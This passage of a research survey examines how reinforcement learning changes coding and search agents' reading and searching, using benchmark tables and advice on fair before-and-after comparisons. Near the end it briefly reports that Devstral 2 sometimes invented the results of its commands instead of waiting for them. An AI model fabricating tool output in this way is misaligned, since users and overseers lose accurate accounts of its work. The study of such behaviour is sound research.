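This comparison is better controlled than a training curve because both models ran in the same harness with the same settings, and the medians cover all tasks, passed or failed. Surge has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks improve models, and it ran these evaluations itself, although other organizations built the benchmarks. Each model attempted each task once. The public DeepSWE leaderboard lists the original model at 31.0% in the same harness, compared with 26.5% in Surge's run, and this gap of about five tasks gives some idea of how much a single run can vary.

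Mehta and colleagues compared the two models by reading pairs of their trajectories on the same tasks. The original model often stopped when its work was nearly complete. In its failed DeepSWE attempts, it passed a median of 86% of the target tests. On a task with 20 listed requirements, it built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed.

The trained model took fewer steps overall, but it checked its work more thoroughly in these pairs. Before editing a website, it noted which components had to stay. In another task, it had to write a program to decompress files in a particular format, with no reference program to check against. It first wrote a compressor so that it could make test files and confirm that its decompressor recovered the originals.

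The pairs came from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they may not represent its behaviour elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench 3, 58 of the trained model's 66 scored attempts failed, so the lower median step count there mostly describes failures that ended sooner. Step counts don't show whether the agent stopped wasting effort on approaches that weren't working or submitted wrong answers earlier.

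The step count also doesn't show which steps disappeared, because Mehta and colleagues do not divide steps into reading, running and editing. The agent may have learned to combine several commands in one step. The run is good evidence that reinforcement learning can raise scores without lengthening attempts, but it doesn't show whether the agent read less.

A second, weaker example comes from a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, which Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained on R2E-Gym in two ways in *FC-SWE*. One version used ordinary group-relative training. The other, FC-SWE, showed the agent the failed patch and the test output whenever its first attempt failed, then let it try again. On SWE-bench Verified, the original model solved 27.9% of tasks on its first attempt and processed about 2.36 million tokens per task. These figures were 38.9% and 1.96 million after ordinary training, and 41.7%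 and 1.89 million after FC-SWE.

Because the harness resends earlier text, these totals change by a larger percentage than the number of turns. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so a 9% cut in turns would produce the 17% fall under ordinary training. Shorter command output would also lower the total.

Late in training (steps 61 to 70), the ordinary version averaged 60.4 turns with a tool call and FC-SWE averaged 62.0, under a limit of 100. Evidence about an earlier failure therefore didn't make attempts noticeably shorter. However, Liufu and colleagues include second attempts in the FC-SWE figure, so the two averages cover different kinds of attempt.

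### Possible reasons for the difference

The table brings together the runs that have figures from before and after training.

| Run | Length of attempt | Tasks solved (%) | Limits in training | Length measured on the same tasks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *LEGO-RL*, OpenHands | 69.9 → 106.7 turns | 63.8 → 68.6 | 200k tokens | Yes |
| *LEGO-RL*, Claude Code | 63.6 → 76.9 turns | 62.4 → 68.2 (peak) | 200k tokens | Yes |
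| Luo and colleagues | 13k → 33k tokens written | 11 → 43 | 100 turns, 128k tokens | No |
| Cao and colleagues | 18 → 25 turns | 24.4 → 39.4 | 50 turns, 32k tokens | No |
| Song and colleagues | 93.6 → 111.2 turns | 57.8 → 61.4 | 150 turns, 108k tokens | Yes |
| Liufu and colleagues, ordinary training | 2.36M → 1.96M tokens processed | 27.9 → 38.9 | 100 turns, 64k tokens | Yes |
| Mehta and colleagues, DeepSWE | 150 → 98 steps | 26.5 → 43.4 | 262k tokens | Yes |

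**The starting model.** Kimi K2.7 Code was by far the largest model here, and it began with the longest attempts. A capable model that already explores at length may have unnecessary steps to cut, while a weaker one that gives up early may have to learn to keep going. The turn counts loosely fit this plausible idea, but they come from different benchmarks, and DeepSWE's large features would lengthen any agent's attempts. The smallest model in the table is also evidence against the idea, since it started with a low score and its attempts still used fewer resources after training.

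**Turn and token limits.** A tight limit can stop attempts from getting longer, which may have happened with Song and colleagues' agent. After reinforcement learning, its attempts most often took 120 to 140 turns, just under the cap of 150. But a high limit doesn't necessarily lead to longer attempts. Kimi had the highest token limit of all the agents, and its attempts became shorter.

**The harness** is the only explanation that has been tested directly. With the same starting model, tasks and token budget, turns on the *LEGO-RL* validation tasks grew by 53% in OpenHands and by 21% in Claude Code. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the gap may be chance. In this test, the harness changed the size of the increase but not its direction. It also can't easily explain why turns grew in some studies and fell in others, because Luo and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues both used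 a simple loop with one shell tool and saw opposite changes.

**The difficulty of the training tasks.** Three of the runs trained on R2E-Gym. Attempts became longer in two of them and used less compute in the third, so the choice of task collection doesn't determine which change occurs. Difficulty also depends on the model. A small model may never solve a task that Kimi solves half the time, in which case it can't learn from that task under a pass-or-fail reward.

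**Partial credit.** Surge's run was the only one to reward partly correct work. Partial credit can rank the attempts in a group even when all of them fail, so training can also shape what the agent does on tasks it cannot yet finish. This might help explain why Kimi's failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 3 became shorter, but it could equally have made them longer, because an agent that earns credit for each extra check has a reason to keep working. Surge did not train a second copy of the model with a pass-or-fail reward, so nobody can separate the effect of partial credit from that of the model or the tasks. Liufu and colleagues' ordinary version used a pass-or-fail reward and still became cheaper to run, which suggests that partial credit isn't necessary. They did penalize malformed tool calls, which may have removed some wasted turns.

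The results also don't correspond to how the studies treated attempts that hit a limit. Cao et al. and Mehta et al. both left such attempts out of the update, but their agents changed in opposite directions.

### A fair comparison

A researcher who wants to know what training did to an agent's information gathering can avoid most of these problems by comparing the model before and after training on the same tasks. The procedure has six steps:

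1. Choose tasks that neither version has trained on, and decide in advance which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to test.
2. Run both versions with the same harness, prompt, effort setting, turn limit and token limit.
3. Make several attempts at each task with each version.
4. Record files opened before the first edit, tokens returned by reads and searches, and calls of each class, as well as total turns.
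5. Subtract the "before" average from the "after" average for each task separately.
6. Report the differences separately for tasks that both versions solve, tasks that neither solves, and tasks that only one solves.

The choice of checkpoint matters because scores vary during training. The *LEGO-RL* run in OpenHands peaked at 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified but ended at 68.6%. Mehta and colleagues committed to the final checkpoint before they ran their tests, so they could not select a checkpoint that happened to score well.

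**Pairing.** Tasks differ from one another far more than training usually changes an agent. Write $\bar{x}_t$ for the average number of files opened on task $t$ before training and $\bar{y}_t$ for the average after. The estimated change over $n$ tasks, and its standard error, are

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\bar{y}_t - \bar{x}_t), \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-task differences. The same formula works for turns or any other count. Suppose that turn counts vary across 100 tasks with a standard deviation of 60, but that the per-task differences have a standard deviation of only 30. The paired standard error is 3 turns. Treating the two sets of attempts as unrelated gives about 8.5 turns, and a real change of 8 turns would then be lost in the noise.

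**Solved and unsolved tasks.** Averages over all attempts mix changes in behaviour with changes in which tasks the agent solves. Consider an invented example with 100 tasks. Training enables the agent to solve 20 more of them and changes nothing about the other 80:

| Tasks | Number | Turns before | Turns after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved by both versions | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Solved only after training | 20 | 80 | 60 |
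| Solved by neither | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| All tasks | 100 | 64 | 60 |

On four-fifths of the tasks, the agent took the same number of turns after training as before, but this is visible only in the separate rows. The averages are misleading. The overall average falls from 64 turns to 60, which could suggest a general gain in efficiency, while the average for successful attempts rises from 40 to 46.7, which could suggest that attempts got longer.

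Excess reading is easiest to identify on tasks the agent solved reliably both before and after training. If the agent now opens twice as many files on such a task and is no more reliable, the task did not require the extra reading. More reading on newly solved tasks is harder to judge, since it may be the reason the agent now succeeds. On tasks that neither version solves, the number of files opened mainly measures how long the agent keeps trying.

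**Repeated attempts.** With one attempt per task, luck determines which group many tasks fall into. In the *LEGO-RL* run in Claude Code, 1,135 training tasks had a higher solve rate in the last pass than in the first, but 471 had a lower one, even with eight attempts per task in each pass. The researchers do not interpret these drops as forgetting, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the solve rate. A task solved once before training and missed once afterward is even weaker evidence of forgetting. One remedy is to group the tasks using half of the attempts and measure behaviour on the other half, so that a lucky short success can't influence both the grouping and the measurement.

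Even when both agents have the same limit, it can hide a change. If the trained agent reaches a 150-turn cap more often than the original did, its average will understate how much longer it would have worked. The cap should be high enough that few attempts reach it, and the report should give the share that do. That share can differ considerably between otherwise similar agents. Late in training in Liufu and colleagues' runs, 10.5% of attempts reached the token limit under ordinary training, compared with 5.2% under FC-SWE.

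What an agent learns in one harness may not carry over to another. *LEGO-RL* reports tests of KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, a coding model trained by another team. It scored 3.4 points higher than the model it was built from in Claude Code, but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. Reading habits could depend on the harness just as much, so comparing the two models in an unfamiliar harness helps to show whether training changed those habits in general or only adapted them to one set of tools.

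**Repeated training.** All of these steps measure what one training run did to one model, so they don't show that the same recipe would do it again. Liufu and colleagues tested each model with three random seeds, but the seeds varied only the attempts, and they trained only one model with each method. *LEGO-RL* also has only one run per harness, because of the cost. To find out why attempts get longer or shorter, a researcher would have to train at least two copies of the same starting model, changing only one part of the training, such as whether the reward gives partial credit or is pass-or-fail, and preferably repeat each run. This is affordable with a small model, although the result may not hold for a model the size of Kimi.

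## Comparing search and research agents before and after training

Search agents that start with short attempts usually search more after reinforcement learning. Several agents that developers had first fine-tuned on long demonstrations made fewer tool calls after reinforcement learning, but at least two others fine-tuned in a similar way searched more. In one training run, the agent stopped searching altogether.

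### How search tasks differ from coding tasks

A typical question for a search agent has a short answer, such as a name or a date. A program can score the answer by comparing it with a reference, or a second language model can judge whether the two mean the same thing. The agent may already know the answer, in which case it can earn the full reward without searching. Coding agents can rarely do the equivalent, because repairing a project usually requires opening it.

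Each search also takes only one short query, returns a few passages and leaves everything else unchanged. Extra searches can still make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search generally improved accuracy on questions that have an answer, but made models worse at declining to answer questions that don't have one.

Researchers call excess searching "over-search". It is either unnecessary search, when the model can answer without searching, or redundant search, when the agent keeps searching after it has found enough evidence.

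### The SAAS experiment

To see how both forms develop, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained a search agent "from scratch" with an outcome-only reward, apparently meaning that they did not first fine-tune it on examples of searching. They describe the setup only for their main experiments, but this run probably used the same one. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several Wikipedia pages. The agent could make up to five searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and each search returned three documents. Its reward was the F1 score, which measures how much the words in its answer overlap with those in the reference answer. They prompted it to search if it lacked some knowledge and allowed it to answer directly otherwise.

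The share of attempts with no search fell almost to zero by step 50. The share of searches made after the agent had found enough evidence rose throughout training and approached 50%.

Tang and colleagues also tracked how many questions the model could answer without searching. The share was only 12.7% at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300, so the first result doesn't mean that most of the searching was unnecessary. Searching helped on the rest. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 29.1% of test questions correctly from memory before training, and 50.2% after outcome-only training with the search tool.

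The agent did not learn when to answer without searching. Tang and colleagues tested three outcome-trained models on seven sets of questions. All three searched on every question they could have answered from memory, and the reward gave them no incentive to skip those searches.

### What counts as sufficient evidence

The 50% figure is harder to interpret, because Tang and colleagues do not explain how they judged that the evidence was sufficient. Their later evaluations instead count a search as redundant if a language-model judge finds that the model's own answer to the query agrees with what the search returned. By this test, only 13–16% of the outcome-trained agents' searches were redundant on average. The share ranged from 3–5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, to 25–30% on TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions.

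The two figures are consistent because the later test checks whether the model already knew one fact, while the training figure concerns whether the agent had gathered enough to answer the whole question.

*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a third test, which counts a search as redundant if an earlier result contained the text of the correct answer. A program can apply this rule without a judge, but Liu and colleagues describe it as a proxy that does not establish what each search contributed.

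An invented example shows how much the choice matters. The question is which country a film's director was born in, and the answer is Canada. The model can name the director but has no information about the director's life.

| Search | What it returns | Fact already known? | Answer text already seen? | Evidence already sufficient? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Who directed the film? | The director's name, and a note that filming took place in Canada | Yes | No | No |
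| 2. Where was the director born? | Toronto, Canada | No | Yes | No |
| 3. What is the director's nationality? | Canadian | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Where did the director grow up? | Toronto | No | Yes | Yes |
| Share of searches that count as redundant | | 25% | 75% | 50% |

Matching the answer text flags search 2, the most useful of the four, because "Canada" happened to appear earlier. Such coincidental matches are more likely with longer questions.

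Even with a perfect judge, a redundant share of 50% can mean only one extra search, as when an agent finds the answer with its first search and makes a second to confirm it. The share doesn't measure how often the second search catches a mistake, so it can't show whether that search is worth making.

### When searching finds no more evidence

Training can raise an agent's accuracy even if the agent finds little more evidence. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with Search-R1, a 2025 recipe that rewards only outcomes, and tested it on the same seven question sets that Tang and colleagues used. The average share of exactly correct answers rose from 14.0% to 37.4%, but the share of attempts in which any search returned the correct answer rose only from 43.0% to 45.8%.

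That share fell on two sets of multi-step questions, from 25.8% to 21.9% on MuSiQue and from 35.2% to 19.2% on Bamboogle. Retrieved evidence supported 84.0% of the agent's correct answers on Bamboogle before training and 42.9% afterward. The agent was increasingly answering from memory, so the number of searches is a poor guide to how much an agent relies on what it reads.

Outcome-only training can also eliminate searching. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a system that divides each question among several agents, one of which does the searching. The researchers trained this searcher on the correctness of the final answer and checked it on 1,000 fixed questions:

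| Training step | Exactly correct answers | Runs with no search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 27.0% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 30.9% | 0.4% |
| 300 | 26.0% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 21.8% | 100% |
| 500 | 19.2% | 100% |

The agent kept writing reports and answers but made no recorded search in any of 20,000 test runs. Accuracy began to fall before the searches disappeared and kept falling afterward, so the agent had not simply learned to skip unnecessary searches. The researchers could not isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, recovery would be difficult because training cannot reinforce successful searches when no attempt includes one.

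### Longer attempts in MCP-Universe RL

Besides training a coding agent, Luo and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on two other kinds of task, with the same pass-or-fail reward and a limit of 40 turns. The research tasks were 2,234 hard questions whose answers require evidence from several web pages. The agent could search Google and read pages, and a language model judged its answers. The 3,315 everyday tasks took place in simulated applications for purposes such as shopping, banking and travel. The agent might have to place an order or move money between accounts, and a program then checked the application's database.

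| Run | Average response length | Success at the start | Peak success | Success at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Under 3,000 → about 40,000 tokens | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Everyday applications | 1,000 → over 5,000 tokens | 0.48 | Near 0.7 | 0.55 |

Luo and colleagues attribute the growth in length during the research run to the agent searching and reading more pages instead of answering from the first result. This is plausible, since the questions were written so that no single page contains the answer. But as with their coding agent, they report only length, which here may include the text of long web pages as well as what the agent wrote.

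The everyday run added roughly 600 tokens for each percentage point of success it gained, compared with about 1,200 in the research run. Its responses still grew fivefold for a gain of seven points, because they were very short before training and a few extra checks of an account or an order could multiply their length.

The gain is also uncertain because each step again used only 16 tasks. If success rates varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, a single step's average would have a standard error of 0.1, which is larger than the whole improvement. Some of the added length probably came from actions that changed an application rather than inspected it, and the published figures do not separate the two.

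### Fewer calls in QuarkMedSearch and REDSearcher

The clearest declines come from agents that already searched at great length. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese medical research agent from Tongyi DeepResearch, an open 30-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained for research. The QuarkMedSearch team fine-tuned it in two stages, first on demonstrations of up to 32,000 tokens and then mostly on demonstrations of 32,000 to 128,000, before training it with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 1, or 0.8 if the format was wrong, and an incorrect answer earned 0. The reward did not depend directly on the number of searches.

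They measured the effect on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are very hard to find on the web:

| | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | BrowseComp-EN (English) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls per correctly answered question | 28.09 → 24.01 | 40.03 → 37.12 |
| Attempts that finished within the limits | 67.6% → 72.5% | 58.0% → 63.5% |
| Score | 55.4% → 57.6% | 45.5% → 47.0% |

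The call counts exclude wrong answers. Newly solved questions tend to need more calls, so including them would more likely hide a decline in calls than create one. Average response length during training, which includes wrong answers, also fell steadily.

Lin, Liang and colleagues had already filtered out demonstrations with repeated queries and kept only the shortest correct one for each task, so reinforcement learning probably wasn't just removing padding that the agent had picked up from its demonstrations.

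The limits on tool calls and context are a better explanation. Before reinforcement learning, about a third of attempts on the Chinese benchmark ran out of one or the other. At that rate, two or three of the eight attempts in a training group would not finish. Such attempts are unlikely to earn a reward, so training discourages whatever made them long.

*REDSearcher* (2026) reports a similar decline in another 30-billion-parameter agent that its developers had fine-tuned on long demonstrations. During reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the agent's average tool calls fell from 100.6 to 90.1, while its average score on four benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 51.3.

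### Does the starting point decide the direction?

These results suggest that agents that begin with few searches learn to make more, while agents fine-tuned on long demonstrations learn to make fewer. Dai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleSearch-VL*, came closest to testing this pattern. They applied the same reinforcement learning to two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, only one of which had first learned from demonstrations by a much larger model.

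Between steps 10 and 100, the version without demonstrations rose from 3.4 to 4.2 rounds per question, while the fine-tuned version barely changed, going from 5.6 to 5.4. The gap narrowed from 2.2 rounds to 1.2, which is consistent with both versions approaching a length that suited the questions. Dai and colleagues do not give figures for the first ten steps, when behaviour can change quickly.

The agents also changed how they searched, which the average doesn't show. On BrowseComp-VL, a benchmark with images, the fine-tuned version used reverse image search on 47% of questions at step 10 and 60% at step 100, even though its total number of rounds hardly changed. In the other version, the share rose from 33% to 74%.

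A second agent that took few steps before training also took more afterward. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MTA-Agent*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on questions that require several linked searches, and its average number of steps rose from 2.27 to 4.28, under a limit of six.

Reinforcement learning may not always lengthen an agent's short searches, however. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SynPlanResearch-R1* that agents often stopped after too few searches and relied on search results without opening the pages. They argue that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what an agent already tries, so an agent that never makes a long search cannot learn that long searches help. They wrote random plans of searches and page visits, had a large model follow them, and fine-tuned the agent on the attempts that reached the right answer. Agents fine-tuned this way first explored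 more deeply during reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues' research agent shows that such demonstrations aren't always necessary, at least for a model that can already reason and use tools.

Two fine-tuned agents are clear exceptions to the rule. In *WebExplorer* (2025), the average number of tool calls rose from about 11 to over 16 during reinforcement learning. *MiroThinker* (2025) reports that attempts were much longer after reinforcement learning than those of the fine-tuned model, with average gains of 8 to 10 points on four benchmarks.

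*MiroThinker* presents this as evidence that performance rises with the number of interactions. A later report from the same project, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), argues that more interactions do not necessarily help. Its newer model scored 16.7% better on average than an older one of the same size, while using about 43% fewer interaction rounds. The report attributes this to an added stage of training in planning, reasoning and summarizing. Because the two models differed in more than reinforcement learning, the comparison doesn't show the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

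Sorting the runs by where they started gives a clearer pattern than dividing them by fine-tuning:

| Run | Fine-tuned on demonstrations first? | Before or early in training | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | No | 2.27 steps | 4.28 steps |
| Dai and colleagues, without demonstrations | No | 3.4 rounds | 4.2 rounds |
| Dai and colleagues, with demonstrations | Yes | 5.6 rounds | 5.4 rounds |
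| *WebExplorer* | Yes | About 11 calls | Over 16 calls |
| Lin, Liang and colleagues, Chinese | Yes | 28.09 calls | 24.01 calls |
| Lin, Liang and colleagues, English | Yes | 40.03 calls | 37.12 calls |
| *REDSearcher* | Yes | 100.6 calls | 90.1 calls |

The agents that began with 28 calls or more made fewer after training, and most of the others made more. No particular number marks the turning point, because steps, rounds and calls are different units and the questions ranged from identifying an object in a picture to finding an obscure fact on the open web. The direction of the change plausibly depends on how close an agent's attempts already come to the limit. An extra search can turn a wrong answer into a right one when attempts end well short of the limit, but if many attempts already reach it, shorter ones succeed more often.

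The version of REDSearcher that works with images supports this reading. It made fewer tool calls after reinforcement learning, especially on easier benchmarks, which its developers attribute to a strict limit of 20 search turns during training. Its scores rose on eight of nine benchmarks but fell from 25.3 to 23.5 on MM-BrowseComp, one of the hardest. This small drop could be chance, or a limit that suits easy questions may have taught the agent to give up too soon on hard ones.

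## Measuring how much of the gathered material the task required

An agent that opened eight files gathered too much only if it could have done as well with fewer. To judge that, a researcher needs an estimate of what the task required, and there are three main ways to get one:

| Method | What counts as needed | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold context | The files or lines that annotators judge necessary and sufficient | One marked set suits every good solution and every model |
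| Removal and rerun | Material whose removal makes the agent do worse | The removal, not chance, caused the difference |
| Shortest success | The fewest searches in any successful attempt | The shortest success wasn't luck |

### How ContextBench marks gold context

*ContextBench* (February 2026) provides gold context for 1,136 tasks from 66 software projects in eight programming languages. Its developers began with 4,497 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. After removing duplicates, they favoured tasks that few agents had solved and tasks whose fixes touched several distant parts of a project. The results therefore show how agents behave on hard tasks, and agents may behave differently on easy ones.

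The annotation has four steps:

1. An annotator starts from the reference patch and traces the functions, classes and data that the changed code depends on, marking as little as possible.
2. GPT-5 tries five times to write a patch using only the marked code. The context passes if at least one patch passes all the tests.
3. If the context passes, a second annotator looks for anything redundant, and the two agree on a final version.
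4. If it fails, two more annotators repeat the work independently, and all three then reconcile their versions.

Each annotation took about 40 minutes on average. The gold contexts average four files and 460 lines per task. They include unchanged code that the fix depends on, which TRAJEVAL's comparison with the reference patch leaves out.

The check in step 2 tests whether the marked code is sufficient much better than it tests whether all of it is necessary. One success in five attempts shows that the marked code can be enough, but GPT-5 might also have succeeded with half of it. *ContextBench* therefore does not claim that its gold contexts are the smallest possible. Some of them are supported only by agreement between annotators, because a task can stay in the benchmark even if GPT-5 never solves it from the marked code.

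A bug can also have more than one good fix. For 82 tasks, the developers derived a separate gold context from each of two or three patches that passed the tests. The contexts for the same task had an average overlap of 0.95 (the code they share divided by all the code in either). But the patches were equivalent in meaning, and the developers traced dependencies the same way each time. A fix that takes a different approach might have a quite different gold context.

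### Recall and precision

Recall and precision work as they do in TRAJEVAL, but with the gold context in place of the reference patch. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the gold context has three files and the agent opens eight, including all three. Its recall is 3/3 = 1.0, its precision is 3/8 = 0.375, and its F1 score is 0.55.

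*ContextBench* first compares five agents, all using GPT-5, on a subset of 500 tasks. Each pair of numbers below gives recall, then precision. "Definitions" are functions, classes and similar units.

| Agent | Files | Definitions | Lines | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.682 / 0.709 | 0.645 / 0.369 | 0.606 / 0.301 | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 0.609 / 0.352 | 0.328 / 0.344 | 0.461 / 0.318 | 45.2% |
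| SWE-agent | 0.726 / 0.537 | 0.625 / 0.312 | 0.476 / 0.228 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.733 / 0.400 | 0.505 / 0.283 | 0.472 / 0.203 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 0.717 / 0.336 | 0.646 / 0.258 | 0.584 / 0.195 | 51.2% |

mini-SWE-agent is a very simple harness that gives the model only a shell. The more elaborate harnesses found at most five percentage points more of the gold files, and their file precision was much lower. This did not visibly hurt their results. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the project's code, had the lowest precision at every level and solved the most tasks. The differences in solve rate are small, though, since a rate near 50% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points.

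The second comparison puts four models in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Files | Definitions | Lines | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.682 / 0.709 | 0.645 / 0.369 | 0.606 / 0.301 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.720 / 0.665 | 0.631 / 0.449 | 0.588 / 0.374 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.587 / 0.752 | 0.393 / 0.632 | 0.313 / 0.529 | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.660 / 0.693 | 0.478 / 0.576 | 0.404 / 0.485 | 40.2% |

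This table contradicts *ContextBench*'s conclusion that all the models favour recall over precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 have higher precision than recall at every level, and GPT-5 has higher precision for files. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 has higher recall throughout. The conclusion fits the comparison of agents better, but all of those agents use GPT-5.

The models that found more of the gold files also solved more tasks. With only four models, this could simply mean that stronger models are better at both.

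All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Devstral 2's figures need particular caution, because it sometimes invented the results of its commands instead of waiting for them. It once wrote 107 actions in a single response, although the harness allowed only one.

### Declared context and opened context

The scores in both tables are based on a list that the agent writes at the end, not on everything it opened. When the agent tries to submit its patch, the harness first prompts it for the file names and line ranges it used. An agent that opened eight files but listed only the three gold ones would have a precision of 1.0, rather than the 0.375 it would get if every opened file counted. Gemini's high precision may therefore mean that it read selectively, or only that it wrote short lists.

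*ContextBench* also has measurements taken during the attempts, which say more about what the models read:

| Model | Retrieval steps per task | Lines per step | Redundancy | Usage drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 5.87 | 119.29 | 0.487 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.38 | 29.74 | 0.708 | 0.196 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.57 | 26.29 | 0.558 | 0.431 |
| Devstral 2 | 22.16 | 11.98 | 0.672 | 0.435 |

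Multiplying the first two columns gives about 700 lines per task for GPT-5, 430 for Claude, 270 for Devstral and 200 for Gemini. The average gold context has 460 lines. This comparison is rough because it multiplies averages and the 460 figure comes from the full benchmark, not the subset. It still suggests that Gemini and Devstral often read too little.

Redundancy is the share of the code in each step that the agent had already seen, averaged over all steps after the first:

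$$\text{redundancy} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{|C_t \cap (C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_{t-1})|}{|C_t|}$$

where $C_t$ is the code that the agent inspected at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. If a step prints 40 lines and the agent has seen 30 of them before, its redundancy is 0.75. Every step has equal weight, so rereading five lines counts as much as rereading 500. The measure also treats a reread that checks an edit like any other.

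Other definitions give lower figures. *CORVUS* (2026) found that 26% (834 of 3,207) of Claude Sonnet 4's file reads on a version of PolyBench were duplicates. *TraceLite* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, in mini-SWE-agent and found that 41.75% of tool outputs overlapped with another output in the same attempt. The definitions and tasks differ too much for these numbers to show whether newer models reread less.

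The usage drop compares what the agent explored with what it declared. It is the share of the gold context the agent had seen that is missing from its final list:

$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap G|}{|E \cap G|}$$

where $G$ is the gold context, $A$ is the declared context and $E$ is everything the agent inspected. Suppose the gold context has ten functions, and the agent opens eight of them but lists five. Its declared recall is 0.5, although it saw 80% of what it needed, and its drop is 0.375.

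*ContextBench* attributes the drop to agents failing to use gold context they had found, and suggests that this explains the low solve rates of Gemini and Devstral. The drop could also occur because an agent used a function but didn't list it. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by removing the unlisted code from the agent's context just before it writes the patch and checking whether the patch gets worse.

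### Useful code that nobody labelled

Low precision can also come from faults in the labels. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) contains 345 file-finding problems built from the development history of 25 projects. The agent might have to find the tests affected by a change, or the source file that caused a test failure. The gold files are mostly those that developers went on to change. Qin and Xie warn that other files may also be useful and that a score based on the share of non-gold material could count them as waste, so they use that share only as a diagnostic.

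One experiment shows how hard the scores can be to interpret. GPT-5.5 was given all the gold files for 45 problems, allowed to search further, and asked to submit up to three files. Its submissions had an average F1 of only 0.63. The agent may have chosen badly, or may have chosen useful files that were not labeled as gold.

File-level labels can also hide unnecessary reading. The median gold file in the benchmark has 515 lines, but the annotated evidence within a file has a median length of only 27 lines, or 4.7% of the file. An agent that prints the whole file has perfect file-level precision even if it needed only one function. Researchers who care about how much an agent reads should therefore also score lines or tokens.

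Agents often read too little here as well. Qin and Xie examined logs from three agents on 287 of the problems. The agents averaged about three to six file accesses per problem, and on 27% to 35% of the problems they never reached a gold file.

### Need changes as the agent works

A single gold context for a whole task cannot show what the agent needs at a given moment. In *StateTape*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead labelled what the agent needed just before each group of edits. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 48 long tasks and examined 403 such moments. Of the tokens in the agent's context, 73.4% were not needed, while 58.5% of the tokens needed for the next edit were missing.

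Most of the unneeded material was reasonable to gather. The agent's own later edits had made 72.3% of it stale, and another 10.4% had already served its purpose. Only the remaining 17.3%, or about 13% of everything in context, was labeled as distractors. There was so much unneeded material mainly because the harness keeps old text.

The figures before the first edit are more relevant to excess reading, because the agent's edits can't yet have made anything stale. At that point the context held about 5,900 tokens, and the first edit did not need about 4,400 of them. Some of that material may have been useful for later edits or for finding the right place to start. The total also includes search results and the agent's own writing.

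GPT-5.4, a language model, applied these labels using the reference patch, and no person has checked them. The labels exclude test code from the needed material, even though agents often learn what a function should do from its tests. The estimate of missing material is probably too high for an agent that solves the task correctly in a different way from the reference patch. Still, the results show that an agent can hold a lot of unnecessary text while lacking most of what it needs, so cutting its reading indiscriminately could make things worse.

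### Removing material and rerunning the task

A researcher can test what an agent needed by taking material away and seeing whether the agent still succeeds, instead of asking experts. Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026), in *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, define a context as sufficient if a model can use it to write a patch that passes the tests. A sufficient context is minimal if removing any single piece makes it insufficient. To find a minimal context, they search for a sufficient subset of the retrieved code, then remove files, functions and blocks until any further removal would make it insufficient.

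They tried this on 10,000 artificial bugs and found a sufficient context for 3,157 of them. On average, the model needed 4.15 of the 49.6 pieces of code it had received, or 8.4%. The share was above 11% when the model received 20 pieces or fewer and below 2% when it received more than 200. These figures cover one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and only the bugs it could fix. A model that knows a library well might need less code.

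A task can also have more than one minimal context. Suppose two helper functions both show how the project formats dates, and the agent needs to see only one of them. The agent succeeds if a researcher removes either function alone, so both look unnecessary, but it fails if the researcher removes both. Jia and colleagues remove pieces cumulatively, which leaves one of the two functions, depending on the order of removal. Their method therefore finds one adequate set, and an agent that read the other function instead made no error.

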